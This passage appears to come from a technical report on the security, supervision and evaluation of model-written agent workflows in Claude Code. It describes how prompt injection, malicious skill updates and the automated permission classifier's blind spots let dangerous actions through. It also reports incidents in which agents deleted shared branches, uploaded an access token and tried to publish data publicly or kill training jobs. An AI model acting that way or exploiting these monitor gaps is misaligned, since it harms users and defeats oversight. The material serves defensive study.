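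When a step fails in *Kaer* (2026), the planner receives only a condition from a list that developers fixed before deployment. It might receive "address no longer exists", for instance, but not the error message, which could contain instructions. The planner then has to find a new address in a trusted source. In a debugging task, the useful detail is often in the error message, so this approach would lose much of what the agent needs. *SPA* (2026) is stricter. Its planner writes a complete plan for each request and never receives what the tools return.

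In Claude Code, the owner can divide such a task into several workflows. The first reads the untrusted material and returns a structured answer, which the main agent uses to write the next script. This restores some flexibility, but the main agent then plans from untrusted data. The schema for the first workflow's answer therefore needs at least as much care as the subagents' permissions.

### Risks of saved and shared workflows

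A saved workflow avoids some of these problems because its owner can review the script once and set permissions to match. But when the owner shares it, other people run code and prompts they didn't write. Claude Code users can save a workflow in their own home folder or in a project's repository, where everyone who copies the project receives it. They can also distribute it in a plugin or a skill (a package of instructions and files that extends what an agent can do).

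If a project workflow and a personal workflow have the same name, Claude Code runs the project's version. A user who types `/audit` in a project copied from a stranger may therefore run the stranger's script instead of their own trusted one. Plugin workflows avoid this conflict because their commands include the plugin's name. Claude Code also lets users skip the approval prompt for a named workflow in a given project, so they should check the script for changes whenever they update the repository.

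Anthropic suggests that a skill's author can tell Claude to treat a shared workflow as a template instead of running it exactly as written. Claude can then adapt it to another project, but a review of the template no longer covers the exact script that will run.

Skill updates are especially risky because users who trusted the old version tend to trust the new one. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested 100 harmless and 100 malicious updates to real skills. Checks for a different publisher, unapproved outside code, and new permissions or tools caught 80 of the malicious updates. The other 20 changed only the instructions, and the system caught them by measuring how much the new text differed from the old.

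At the strictest setting, the system also flagged 37 of the 100 harmless updates. A looser setting flagged only five of them and still caught every malicious update. The researchers compared the settings on the same 200 updates, so the results might be worse on new ones. A digital signature solves only part of the problem, because it can show who published an update and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the publisher means well or whether someone has stolen the publisher's account.

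Badhe and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracks sensitive text while a skill runs. It blocked 200 of 250 unsafe workflows, including every case where the text passed through tools it could observe. It missed all 50 cases where a model reworded the text internally, because it searched for the original words.

This weakness matters for subagents because they constantly reword what they read when they summarize it. CaMeL's labels handle rewording better because they follow each value from its source, so the quarantined model's entire answer stays untrusted however it is worded. A workflow runtime could likewise label every result from a subagent that has read untrusted text, and keep those results from subagents with powerful tools. As in the example of Bob's address, this rule would block useful results along with harmful ones.

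## Approving and supervising a run

Permissions limit what a run can do, but someone still has to decide whether to start it, whether to let it continue and whether to trust the result. If each of the 101 subagents in the route audit makes 20 tool calls, the run contains 2,020 calls. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take a person more than five and a half hours, so in practice people approve the plan, watch part of the work, or leave the individual actions to an automated reviewer.

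### When Claude Code asks

Claude Code's approval prompt lists the planned phases and lets the user start the run, cancel it or read the script first. Whether the prompt appears depends on the session's permission mode, which sets what Claude Code can do without asking. The table combines the launch rules in Anthropic's manual with the overview of modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

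| Permission mode | What subagents can generally do without asking | When Claude Code asks before a workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files | Every run, unless the user has exempted that named workflow in that project |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, and run common file commands | Same as Manual |
| Auto | Anything that an automated reviewer allows | First launch only, and never when the `ultracode` setting is on |
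| Bypass permissions | Almost anything | Never |
| Unattended runs | Depends on the mode and the rules the developer has set | Never; the rules decide whether the workflow can start |

Auto mode matters most because it is now the default. Anthropic made it the starting mode for new sessions on three paid plans on 14 August 2026 and has since extended it to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic also recommends it for workflows. A user who keeps the defaults approves the first workflow, and every later script starts without a prompt, however different it is from the first. An explicit rule to ask before any workflow should restore the prompt, because such rules apply in every mode.

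For an unattended nightly audit, the owner can allow a single saved workflow by name. That is safer than allowing all workflows, which would include scripts that nobody has read.

Users have also started workflows by accident. The trigger word was originally "workflow", and Vonk (2026), on the SparkOne blog, says Anthropic changed it to `ultracode` because such an ordinary word was launching many agents without users noticing.

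Even a user who reads the prompt may misunderstand what it permits. In June 2026, the security company PromptArmor reported in *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* that workflow subagents inherited the session's permission mode, although Anthropic's documentation said they always ran in accept-edits mode. A user in bypass mode could therefore have expected a subagent to ask before running a risky command, when it would have run the command without asking. PromptArmor described no resulting harm, and the current manual no longer says that subagents always run in accept-edits mode.

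### What the script reveals

The script for the route audit shows that one subagent lists the files, another audits each file, and the last line removes empty results. A careful reader could notice that the script never compares the number of results with the number of files. With an ordinary agent, there is no such plan to read before the run. The owner can also compare the saved script with last month's version and run the same plan again.

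However, the script contains only a template for each auditor's prompt, not the list of files, the commands an auditor will run, or what the auditor will do when a route depends on a component elsewhere. One approval covers all of those later decisions. With an ordinary agent in Manual mode, the user would at least see an approval prompt before each risky command.

The protection those prompts offer depends on whether people read them. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about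 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during the session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. The study also supported a product decision that Anthropic wanted to make.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had let the agent act without prompts in 80 of these, and the prompt didn't make the effect of the action clear in 31, with some reports falling into both groups. For example, a prompt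 to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code that file contains. A user who reads only the phase names in a workflow prompt takes a similar risk.

People seem to review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) offers a possible reason: plans and previews of file changes give users far more information than most prompts, which show only a single line of raw command. This favours asking users to approve a script rather than 2,020 separate actions. But users may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because they have noticed a danger, and a plan in prose is easier to judge than a program.

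Asking for approval less often can also let attacks through. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who became more likely to approve with each prompt. When the system asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 percentage points of that came from actions the system allowed without asking. The paper assumed how quickly users tire, so the exact figures mean little. But workflows have the same problem, because a person who approves a script can't catch a dangerous choice that the script leaves to a subagent.

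### Checking a plan with software

Software can check a plan for faults before anyone approves it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 issue reports from 13 open-source frameworks for building agent workflows. They classified 783 as workflow bugs, meaning faults in how the steps fit together. In one real case, an analysis step passed its work to a verification step that always passed it back. The loop cost $47,000, for a job that should have cost under $50.

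Their tool, APSIS, converts a workflow into a graph

W = (V, E, Σ, κ, λ)

where:

- V is the set of steps.
- E is the set of connections between them.
- Σ is the set of shared places where steps store data.
- κ gives the kind of each step, such as an agent or a human checkpoint.
- λ adds labels for behaviour, such as whether a step can run without a certain input.

APSIS then searches the graph for 12 patterns. To find a runaway loop, it looks for a group of steps that can all reach one another but have no valid exit. It also looks for two steps that may write to the same place at the same time with no rule for combining their results. In one of NVIDIA's example workflows, this could make one batch of summaries overwrite another.

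Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 faulty workflows and the corrected version of each.

| Checker | Faulty workflows caught | Corrected workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyser | 7% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 88% | 67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The language models caught about as many faults as APSIS but also flagged roughly half or more of the corrected workflows. Anyone who asks a model to review a script should therefore expect false alarms and ask for evidence they can check.

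APSIS's precision was 91%, but half of the test workflows were faulty. If only one workflow in ten were faulty, the same error rates would give a precision of

(0.1 × 0.84) ÷ (0.1 × 0.84 + 0.9 × 0.08) ≈ 54%

That would still be useful for a check that takes under a second. Chen and colleagues also ran APSIS on more than 40 active open-source projects and found 36 new bugs. Maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three.

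This method would be harder to apply to a free-form script. APSIS reads a graph that a developer has declared, so it can resolve most of the possible connections before the run. It treats any connection it can't resolve as unsafe. In a Claude Code script, the number of subagents and the text of their prompts often depend on earlier answers, so the same rule could flag many sound scripts.

The bigger obstacle is that prompts describe a subagent's behaviour in prose. Two prompts might tell different subagents to update the same configuration file, but the script has no variable for that file and declares no connection between the subagents. About three quarters of the bugs that Chen and colleagues studied depended on how steps behaved, and APSIS without its behavioural patterns caught only 50% of the faulty workflows. Some patterns would still carry over. For example, a loop without a maximum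 number of rounds is visible in ordinary code, although Claude Code's limit on subagents would eventually stop it.

### Watching and interrupting a run

Once a run starts, the user can follow it in the progress view, which groups the subagents by phase and can filter them by status. The user can open a subagent to see the input to each listed tool call and the beginning of each result. If the user stops the run, some subagents' processes may take time to exit. Turning off the workflow feature doesn't end a run that has already started.

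Some users seem to replace approval with this kind of supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users more often turn on automatic approval and more often interrupt the agent. A single agent is much easier to follow than the 16 that a workflow runs at once by default. People also have fewer natural occasions to look. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

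The script can't pause for planned user input, so Anthropic advises users who want to approve work between stages to run each stage as its own workflow. In the route audit, the first workflow would return a list of routes that seem to lack a login check. The owner would take the routes that are meant to be public off the list and pass the rest to a second workflow to fix.

Splitting the job into several workflows doesn't guarantee a pause between them, however. With the `ultracode` setting on, Claude can turn one request into several workflows in a row, such as one to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. In auto mode, no approval prompt appears between them. The owner should therefore request only the audit first, and ask for the repairs after reading the findings.

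The owner can also tell Claude to wait for a review before changing anything. In auto mode, the automated reviewer blocks actions it sees that break this restriction, even if it would normally allow them. But the reviewer checks the conversation for the restriction each time, so the restriction can be lost when the conversation is compacted. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that denies the action.

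### Reviewing the record

After a run, the owner can inspect the script, the prompts, the tool calls and the results. Few people will read all 2,020 tool calls, so it helps to look for calls that shouldn't be there. The auditors only needed to read files, so any file edit or network request is worth investigating. The owner could then read the full record for a few routes, including some where the auditor reported no fault.

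A review after the agent has acted can't prevent harm, so it suits work that is easy to undo, such as edits to files under version control. Deletions in a live database need approval before they run.

### Automated reviewers and their errors

In auto mode, the reviewer is a model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows most reads and most file edits inside the project. Most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier.

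Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews an agent's actions in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again and reasons before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also doesn't see the results of tool calls, which could contain malicious instructions.

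| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

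A 17% miss rate matters more when many agents are running. If the subagents in one run attempt ten such actions and the classifier's misses are independent, it stops all ten only about 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰).

Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go. It allowed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that 36.8% of actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which never reached the classifier. Of the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. These tasks were much harder than everyday work, so the figures don't contradict Anthropic's.

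The gap in coverage affects the route audit. If an auditor tries to fix a route instead of reporting it, auto mode will normally allow the edit without sending it to the classifier. The owner has to prevent this by giving auditors no tool for editing files.

Anthropic strengthened the classifier before making auto mode the default. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. On attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of that gap.

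In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with OpenAI's automated reviewer. The difference is weak evidence of how well the reviewers work, because nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models.

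The evidence favours the classifier over a user who clicks through prompts, but it doesn't show that the classifier is better than careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Why a script's prompt is not the user's request

The classifier reads the user's messages to judge whether the user has authorised an action. In a subagent's session, the instruction from the main agent or the script takes the place of a user message. Anthropic points out that if the classifier accepted that instruction as the user's own, every delegated task would look fully authorised.

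Suppose the owner asks for an audit and adds, "Tidy up afterwards." The main agent might write a script that tells a subagent, "Delete every branch whose name starts with 'test'. The user has approved this." The owner did not approve those deletions, and some of the branches may belong to colleagues. If the classifier accepted that claim as proof of approval, the main agent could give itself any permission by writing that the user had approved it. Marking script prompts as computed text prevents this.

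This caution also hinders users who do want the branches deleted, since a sentence in the script won't establish their consent. They should name the branches in their own request. According to Anthropic, a general statement such as "you can force-push" doesn't lift a block, because the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

The classifier also checks a subagent's task before it starts and its work when it finishes. If the final check finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top.

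### Monitoring inside Anthropic and public incidents

Anthropic's employees use auto mode by default in Claude Code. The company describes, in general terms, screening what agents read for malicious instructions, reviewing risky actions before they run, and logging cases where agents misbehaved. In one logged case, an agent deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

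The classifier has stopped some actions with larger consequences. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic doesn't attribute either case to a model-written workflow.

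A brief search found no public report of serious harm caused by a model-written workflow. This is weak evidence of safety, because the feature has been widely available only since May 2026 and companies have little reason to publish their mistakes.

The closest public case concerns wasted money. *Claude's UltraCode Burned 1.7M Tokens With No Output*, a second-hand account, reports that one user's run consumed 1.7 million tokens within minutes and produced nothing, after a subagent got stuck in a loop. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes how a main agent ran a version-control command that erased 25 drafts its subagent had just written. There is no sign that a workflow script was involved in the second case.

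Other kinds of agents have caused more serious accidents. Chen and colleagues cite an agent in the code editor Cursor that deleted a company's live database and backups within seconds while trying to fix a configuration error. The agent had a credential with far more access than the job needed, and nobody had to confirm the deletion. The company recovered its data from a snapshot that the agent had missed.

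## Measuring capability when the harness varies

An agent is a model plus a harness, so a benchmark score measures the two together, although leaderboards usually list it under the model's name alone. An evaluator can compare two models by running both in the same harness and publishing the harness version.

That remedy only partly works when the model writes some of the harness itself. Two attempts at the same task may run different scripts, so the score depends on which script the model happened to write as well as on how well the subagents carried it out.

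### Ten models in seven harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of harness matters among those that developers had already built. Its 300 tasks cover business operations, content production, research and analysis, software engineering, systems engineering and web development. In one task, the agent collects application materials and has to notice that a revised CV replaces an earlier one, but that the declaration that came with the earlier CV is still valid.

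Ordinary code checks the finished files. It divides each task into three to seven parts and computes

score = g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where xⱼ is 1 if part j passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. The factor g is 0 if the agent did something prohibited, such as disclosing sensitive data, and 1 otherwise. An agent that fails only a report worth 0.21 therefore scores 0.79.

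The researchers ran all seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general tasks, and with seven models on 26 tasks that involve images or other media. Each harness kept its own prompts, tools and context management, but all had the same starting files, 200,000-token context threshold and 150-turn limit. The table shows average scores on the general tasks, out of 100. "Full credit" means passing every part of a task.

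| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Gap in score | Gap in full-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenClaw, 73.1 | Nanobot, 66.5 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Goose, 69.6 | Nanobot, 64.2 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Code, 69.5 | Nanobot, 64.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode, 70.3 | Nanobot, 61.8 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Goose, 69.9 | Codex, 64.8 | 5.1 | 13.5 |
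| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Codex, 69.5 | OpenClaw, 64.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Codex, 68.3 | Nanobot, 60.9 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | OpenCode, 69.5 | Claude Code, 60.0 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Hermes, 59.6 | Nanobot, 52.2 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenCode, 65.1 | Goose, 25.9 | 39.2 | 16.1 |

Six of the seven harnesses came first for at least one model. Every combination ran only once, so some of each gap is due to chance. Yao and colleagues give 95% intervals of about ±3.5 points for two of these comparisons. With errors of that size, seven equally good harnesses would typically show a gap of about three points between the best and the worst. Chance could therefore account for much of Luna's five-point gap, but not for Kimi's nine-point gap or Qwen's 39-point gap.

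A further test gives a more realistic estimate of what a user could gain. The researchers picked a harness for each model using some of the tasks, then tested that choice on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and left average scores almost unchanged.

Higher spending didn't reliably improve results. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot cost about three times as much as OpenClaw and earned full credit on fewer tasks (24.8% versus 31.0%). *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares 66 combinations of model and harness, also reports that the same model can cost several times as much with one harness as with another.

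### Large gaps, small gaps and the choice of models

*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the choice of harness had almost no effect on measured time horizon. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR compared its own simple harnesses with Claude Code running Opus 4.5 and Codex running GPT-5. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's harness in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%, so neither was significantly better. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary result.

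Other evaluators have found much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites monitoring by the research group Epoch AI in which changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also cites the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a smaller version of that benchmark in one harness and 34% in another.

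These results are compatible if the large gaps come mostly from harnesses that suit a model or a task badly. In Harness-Bench, five of the seven harnesses have overall averages within one point of each other, and the other two account for most of the low scores.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. On one programming benchmark, the scores of the six leading models spanned 4.9 points in a shared harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from switching to Claude Code. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in both a common harness and its maker's own. The estimated effects of the models spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.087 for the harnesses.

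But the eight models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and a wide range of models makes any harness effect look small by comparison. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On questions about long patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model. With only three of the five models, the figure was 1.45, so whether the model or the harness matters more depends on which models are compared.

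Wang, Zhao and Ding divide each score into parts:

y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

- μ is the average over all models, harnesses and runs.
- α is how far the model's own average lies above or below μ.
- β is the same for the harness.
- γ is the interaction, the extra amount by which this model does better or worse in this harness than α and β predict.
- ε is the difference between one run and the average for that pair.

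On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between runs for 18%.

Harnesses often differ more in whether the agent finishes than in how well it answers. In the same study, the share of questions that received any answer differed by up to 0.54 between harnesses. On questions that every harness answered, scores mostly differed by 0.02 to 0.06. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern with three strong models on 36 long research tasks. The harness changed a model's best-of-three score by at most 0.035. It changed the average of three attempts more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi-K2.7-Code.

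*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models finish a run and how often they solve the task as separate measures, using 52,168 runs. It found that the harness in which a model finishes most reliably isn't always the one in which it solves the most tasks. An evaluator should therefore report the two separately.

### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

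Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on the harness. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less across harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). For full-credit rates, the relationship disappeared (+0.16). A strong model may get most of a task right in any harness but still need a good one to earn full credit.

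Starace (2026) predicted before collecting data that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* contradicted this. Starace ran five models in three harnesses: a plain loop, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst harness was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 14 points, or 28 after Starace removed attempts that a software defect had spoiled.

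There is reason for some caution about the 28 points, because the plain loop had a web browser while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also ran every model with reasoning mode off. Even so, evaluators can't assume that harness effects will fade as models improve.

### When the model writes a new harness each time

In the equation from *MedicalHarness*, the evaluator chooses the model and the harness separately. A model that writes its own workflow chooses part of the harness too, so its skill at writing scripts counts towards the model's own effect, and its luck with a particular script looks like noise. Running each script more than once separates the luck with scripts from the luck of execution. If Y is the score of a run on one task and W is the script, then

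Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | W]) + E[Var(Y | W)]

The term Var(E[Y | W]) measures how much average scores differ between workflows. The term E[Var(Y | W)] measures how much scores vary between runs of the same workflow, averaged over workflows.

Suppose the owner of the web application deletes ten login checks from a copy of the project. The model writes an audit script in each of three fresh sessions, and each script runs three times. The table shows how many of the ten missing checks each run finds.

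| Script | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| C (skips older `.js` files) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The overall average is 7, and the squared distances of the nine results from 7 add up to 48. If every run had scored its script's average, the sum would be 3 × (2² + 1² + 3²) = 42. Differences between scripts therefore account for 42/48, or 87.5%, of the variation, and differences between runs of the same script account for the rest.

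The 42 is slightly too high, because an average of three runs still contains some luck. The usual correction gives a variance of 6 ÷ 6 = 1 between runs of one script and (42 ÷ 2 − 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 between scripts. With k scripts and n runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(6.7/k + 1/(kn))

| How the owner uses 12 runs | Standard error, in faults |
|---|---|
| 12 scripts, one run each | 0.8 |
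| 6 scripts, two runs each | 1.1 |
| 1 script, 12 runs | 2.6 |

Rerunning a single script 12 times and looking only at the spread of those runs would give a standard error of 0.3, about a ninth of the true figure. Running new scripts gives the best estimate of the average, but only rerunning the same script can show where the variation comes from. On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, luck with individual scripts largely averages out, so one run per task can give a fair overall score but little information about any single task.

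The owner can also use this split to decide what to fix. If most of the variation is between scripts, the owner should test scripts before use and keep a good one. If it is between runs of the same script, better subagents or repeated audits will help more.

Programs that a model writes for the same purpose can differ widely in quality. *Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) had models write planning programs five times for each kind of puzzle. On a maze task, the standard deviation of one model's success rate was 0.55, the highest possible for five scores between 0 and 1, which means some programs solved essentially every maze and others none. The paper's own method of writing programs removed this variation on 14 of 15 tasks, so a better writing process can reduce it.

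*Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) needed 371 attempts to generate 300 agents that ran. It measured consistency only among those 300, which leaves out the worst outcomes. A script that doesn't run gives the user no result, so an evaluator should count failed generations as zeros.

Scripts can also look different but do the same job. In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows* (2026), an agent repeatedly wrote workflows for the same genetic analysis. The workflows had 3 to 11 steps, yet 95% of the runs that could be evaluated reproduced the reference result exactly. Comparing the text of two scripts therefore can't replace comparing their scores.

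Results also vary between runs of the same workflow. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) describes two runs with identical workflow files, prompts and random seed. Judges compared each result with a plain agent's. The workflow won all six comparisons in the first run and lost all six in the second, when the agent got stuck rereading a log. In *WatchPoint* (2026), about 12% of web-development tasks switched between pass and fail when the same model tried them again, even at temperature zero.

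### A test protocol

The following protocol tests whether model-written workflows improve results, and whether any gain comes from the plan or from its execution.

1. Choose tasks that suit the question and check that they are fair. Shi and colleagues rejected roughly a third of their hardest candidate tasks as broken, including one whose tests demanded log messages in a format that the instructions never mentioned. Record everything about the harness that stays the same, such as its version, its instructions for writing workflows and the runtime's limits.

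2. Run each task in three modes, as Li and colleagues did with DynaFlow: answering directly, choosing whether to write a workflow, and having to write one. Suppose that the direct mode solves 60 of 100 tasks, the forced mode 70, and both modes 50 of the same tasks. A model that always chose correctly would solve 80. If it solves 65 when it can choose, it would do better to write a workflow every time. Estimate these figures from repeated runs, because a task solved once by luck makes the 80 too high.

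3. Give every mode the same total number of tokens, including those for writing the script and for subagents that fail. A single agent can't make good use of two million tokens in one context window, so let it revise its answer or make several attempts and choose among them without seeing the solution. Then repeat part of the test with a much larger budget, as METR did, to check that the limit isn't deciding the result.

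4. Include one good static workflow and run it as many times as the model-written ones. Choose it on separate practice tasks. Without this baseline, which Wang, Xu and colleagues also used, gains from extra attempts can look like gains from new scripts. Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, show why a fixed order of steps is a serious competitor. With the same models, prompts and tools, it produced correct output slightly more often than a model that chose each step, and used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. The model-controlled version, however, passed every test for a program more often, for example in 93.7% of runs against 91.0% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

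5. Keep the subagents' models the same when comparing main agents, as ClawArena-Team did. A separate test can keep the scripts and change the subagents.

6. Freeze each script and run it again with fresh subagents. The spread between these runs measures execution, and the spread between the scripts' averages measures planning. In Claude Code, each replay needs a new session, because a relaunch in the same session can return saved results. If the main agent writes a second script after seeing the first one's results, only the first can be replayed cleanly.

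7. Compare the modes task by task. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains that matched differences give a narrower range of uncertainty than two separate averages, because hard tasks lower both scores. When calculating the uncertainty, keep all scripts and runs for a task together.

8. Publish the scripts, the full records of the runs, the failed generations and the costs. Other people can then replay the scripts, and can see whether a higher score came with a tenfold bill.

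The replays use the most tokens. Twenty tasks with five scripts each and two runs per script come to 200 runs in the forced mode alone. If each run uses two million tokens, as the route audit did, the total is 400 million. An evaluator with a smaller token budget can run every task once in each mode and replay scripts for only a few tasks.

### When a weak harness hides what a model can do

Under-elicitation occurs when a test fails to bring out an ability that the model has. A clear example is Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The model scored 33.3% in a general-purpose harness and 42.2% in CORE-Agent, a harness for this benchmark, according to HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. It scored 77.8% in the Claude Code harness, according to HAL's page *Claude Code*. After also correcting some grading errors by hand,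 HAL announced in *CORE-Bench Hard* that it considered the benchmark solved.

The Claude Code run got the better result even though it cost $87, compared with $169 for the CORE-Agent run. The model mattered too, since the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 42.2% in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 could do the work, but most of that ability didn't show in its results with two of the three harnesses.

Small mismatches can have the same effect. Qwen's 25.9 points in Goose were partly due to its repeated requests for a file-reading tool called `read` or `read_file`, which Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through the command line. Wang, Zhao and Ding found that Hermes hid its tools behind a search function, which caused problems for a related Qwen model. Turning the search off raised the model's score on 12 browser tasks from 0.17 to 0.50.

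A capability score is best read as a lower bound. If the test is sound, a high score shows that the model can do the tasks, but a low score may only show that the harness was poor. Starace notes that METR treats its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. He also notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the harness for two models and less on the others. Such unequal effort can make one model look weaker than another.

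A workflow that a model writes for itself can make the model look less capable than it is, as often happened with DynaFlow's main agent before training. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should therefore test it in every mode in the protocol and in a harness tuned by skilled people. The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, so the evaluator should pick the best arrangement on practice tasks and report its score on new ones.

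A harness can also make a model look better than it is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a harness with extensive task-specific support may do part of the task itself. If a developer's script already lists every route and describes the shared login component, a high score is little evidence that the model could have found them itself. Someone who plans to run that script every night can still rely on the score if it is the average over runs, not the best run.

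## Measuring safety when the harness varies

A safety test can make a system look safer than it is, which is a more dangerous error than underestimating a model's abilities because its harness is weak. Developers usually run standard safety benchmarks on the bare model, which gets one prompt and returns one answer. The same model may behave differently inside a harness, where it may see only part of a request, get different instructions or have tools that change files.

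### Six models in three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks, first with direct access and then in three simple harnesses, which the study calls scaffolds. Gringras pre-registered the study by publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and later added the sycophancy benchmark in an addendum. The results cover 60,112 scored answers.

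- BBQ has 800 questions that invite a social stereotype. When the passage doesn't settle the question, the safe answer is "unknown".
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that test truthfulness.
- XSTest and OR-Bench supply 500 requests. The model should refuse 125 of them and answer the other 375, which only sound dangerous.
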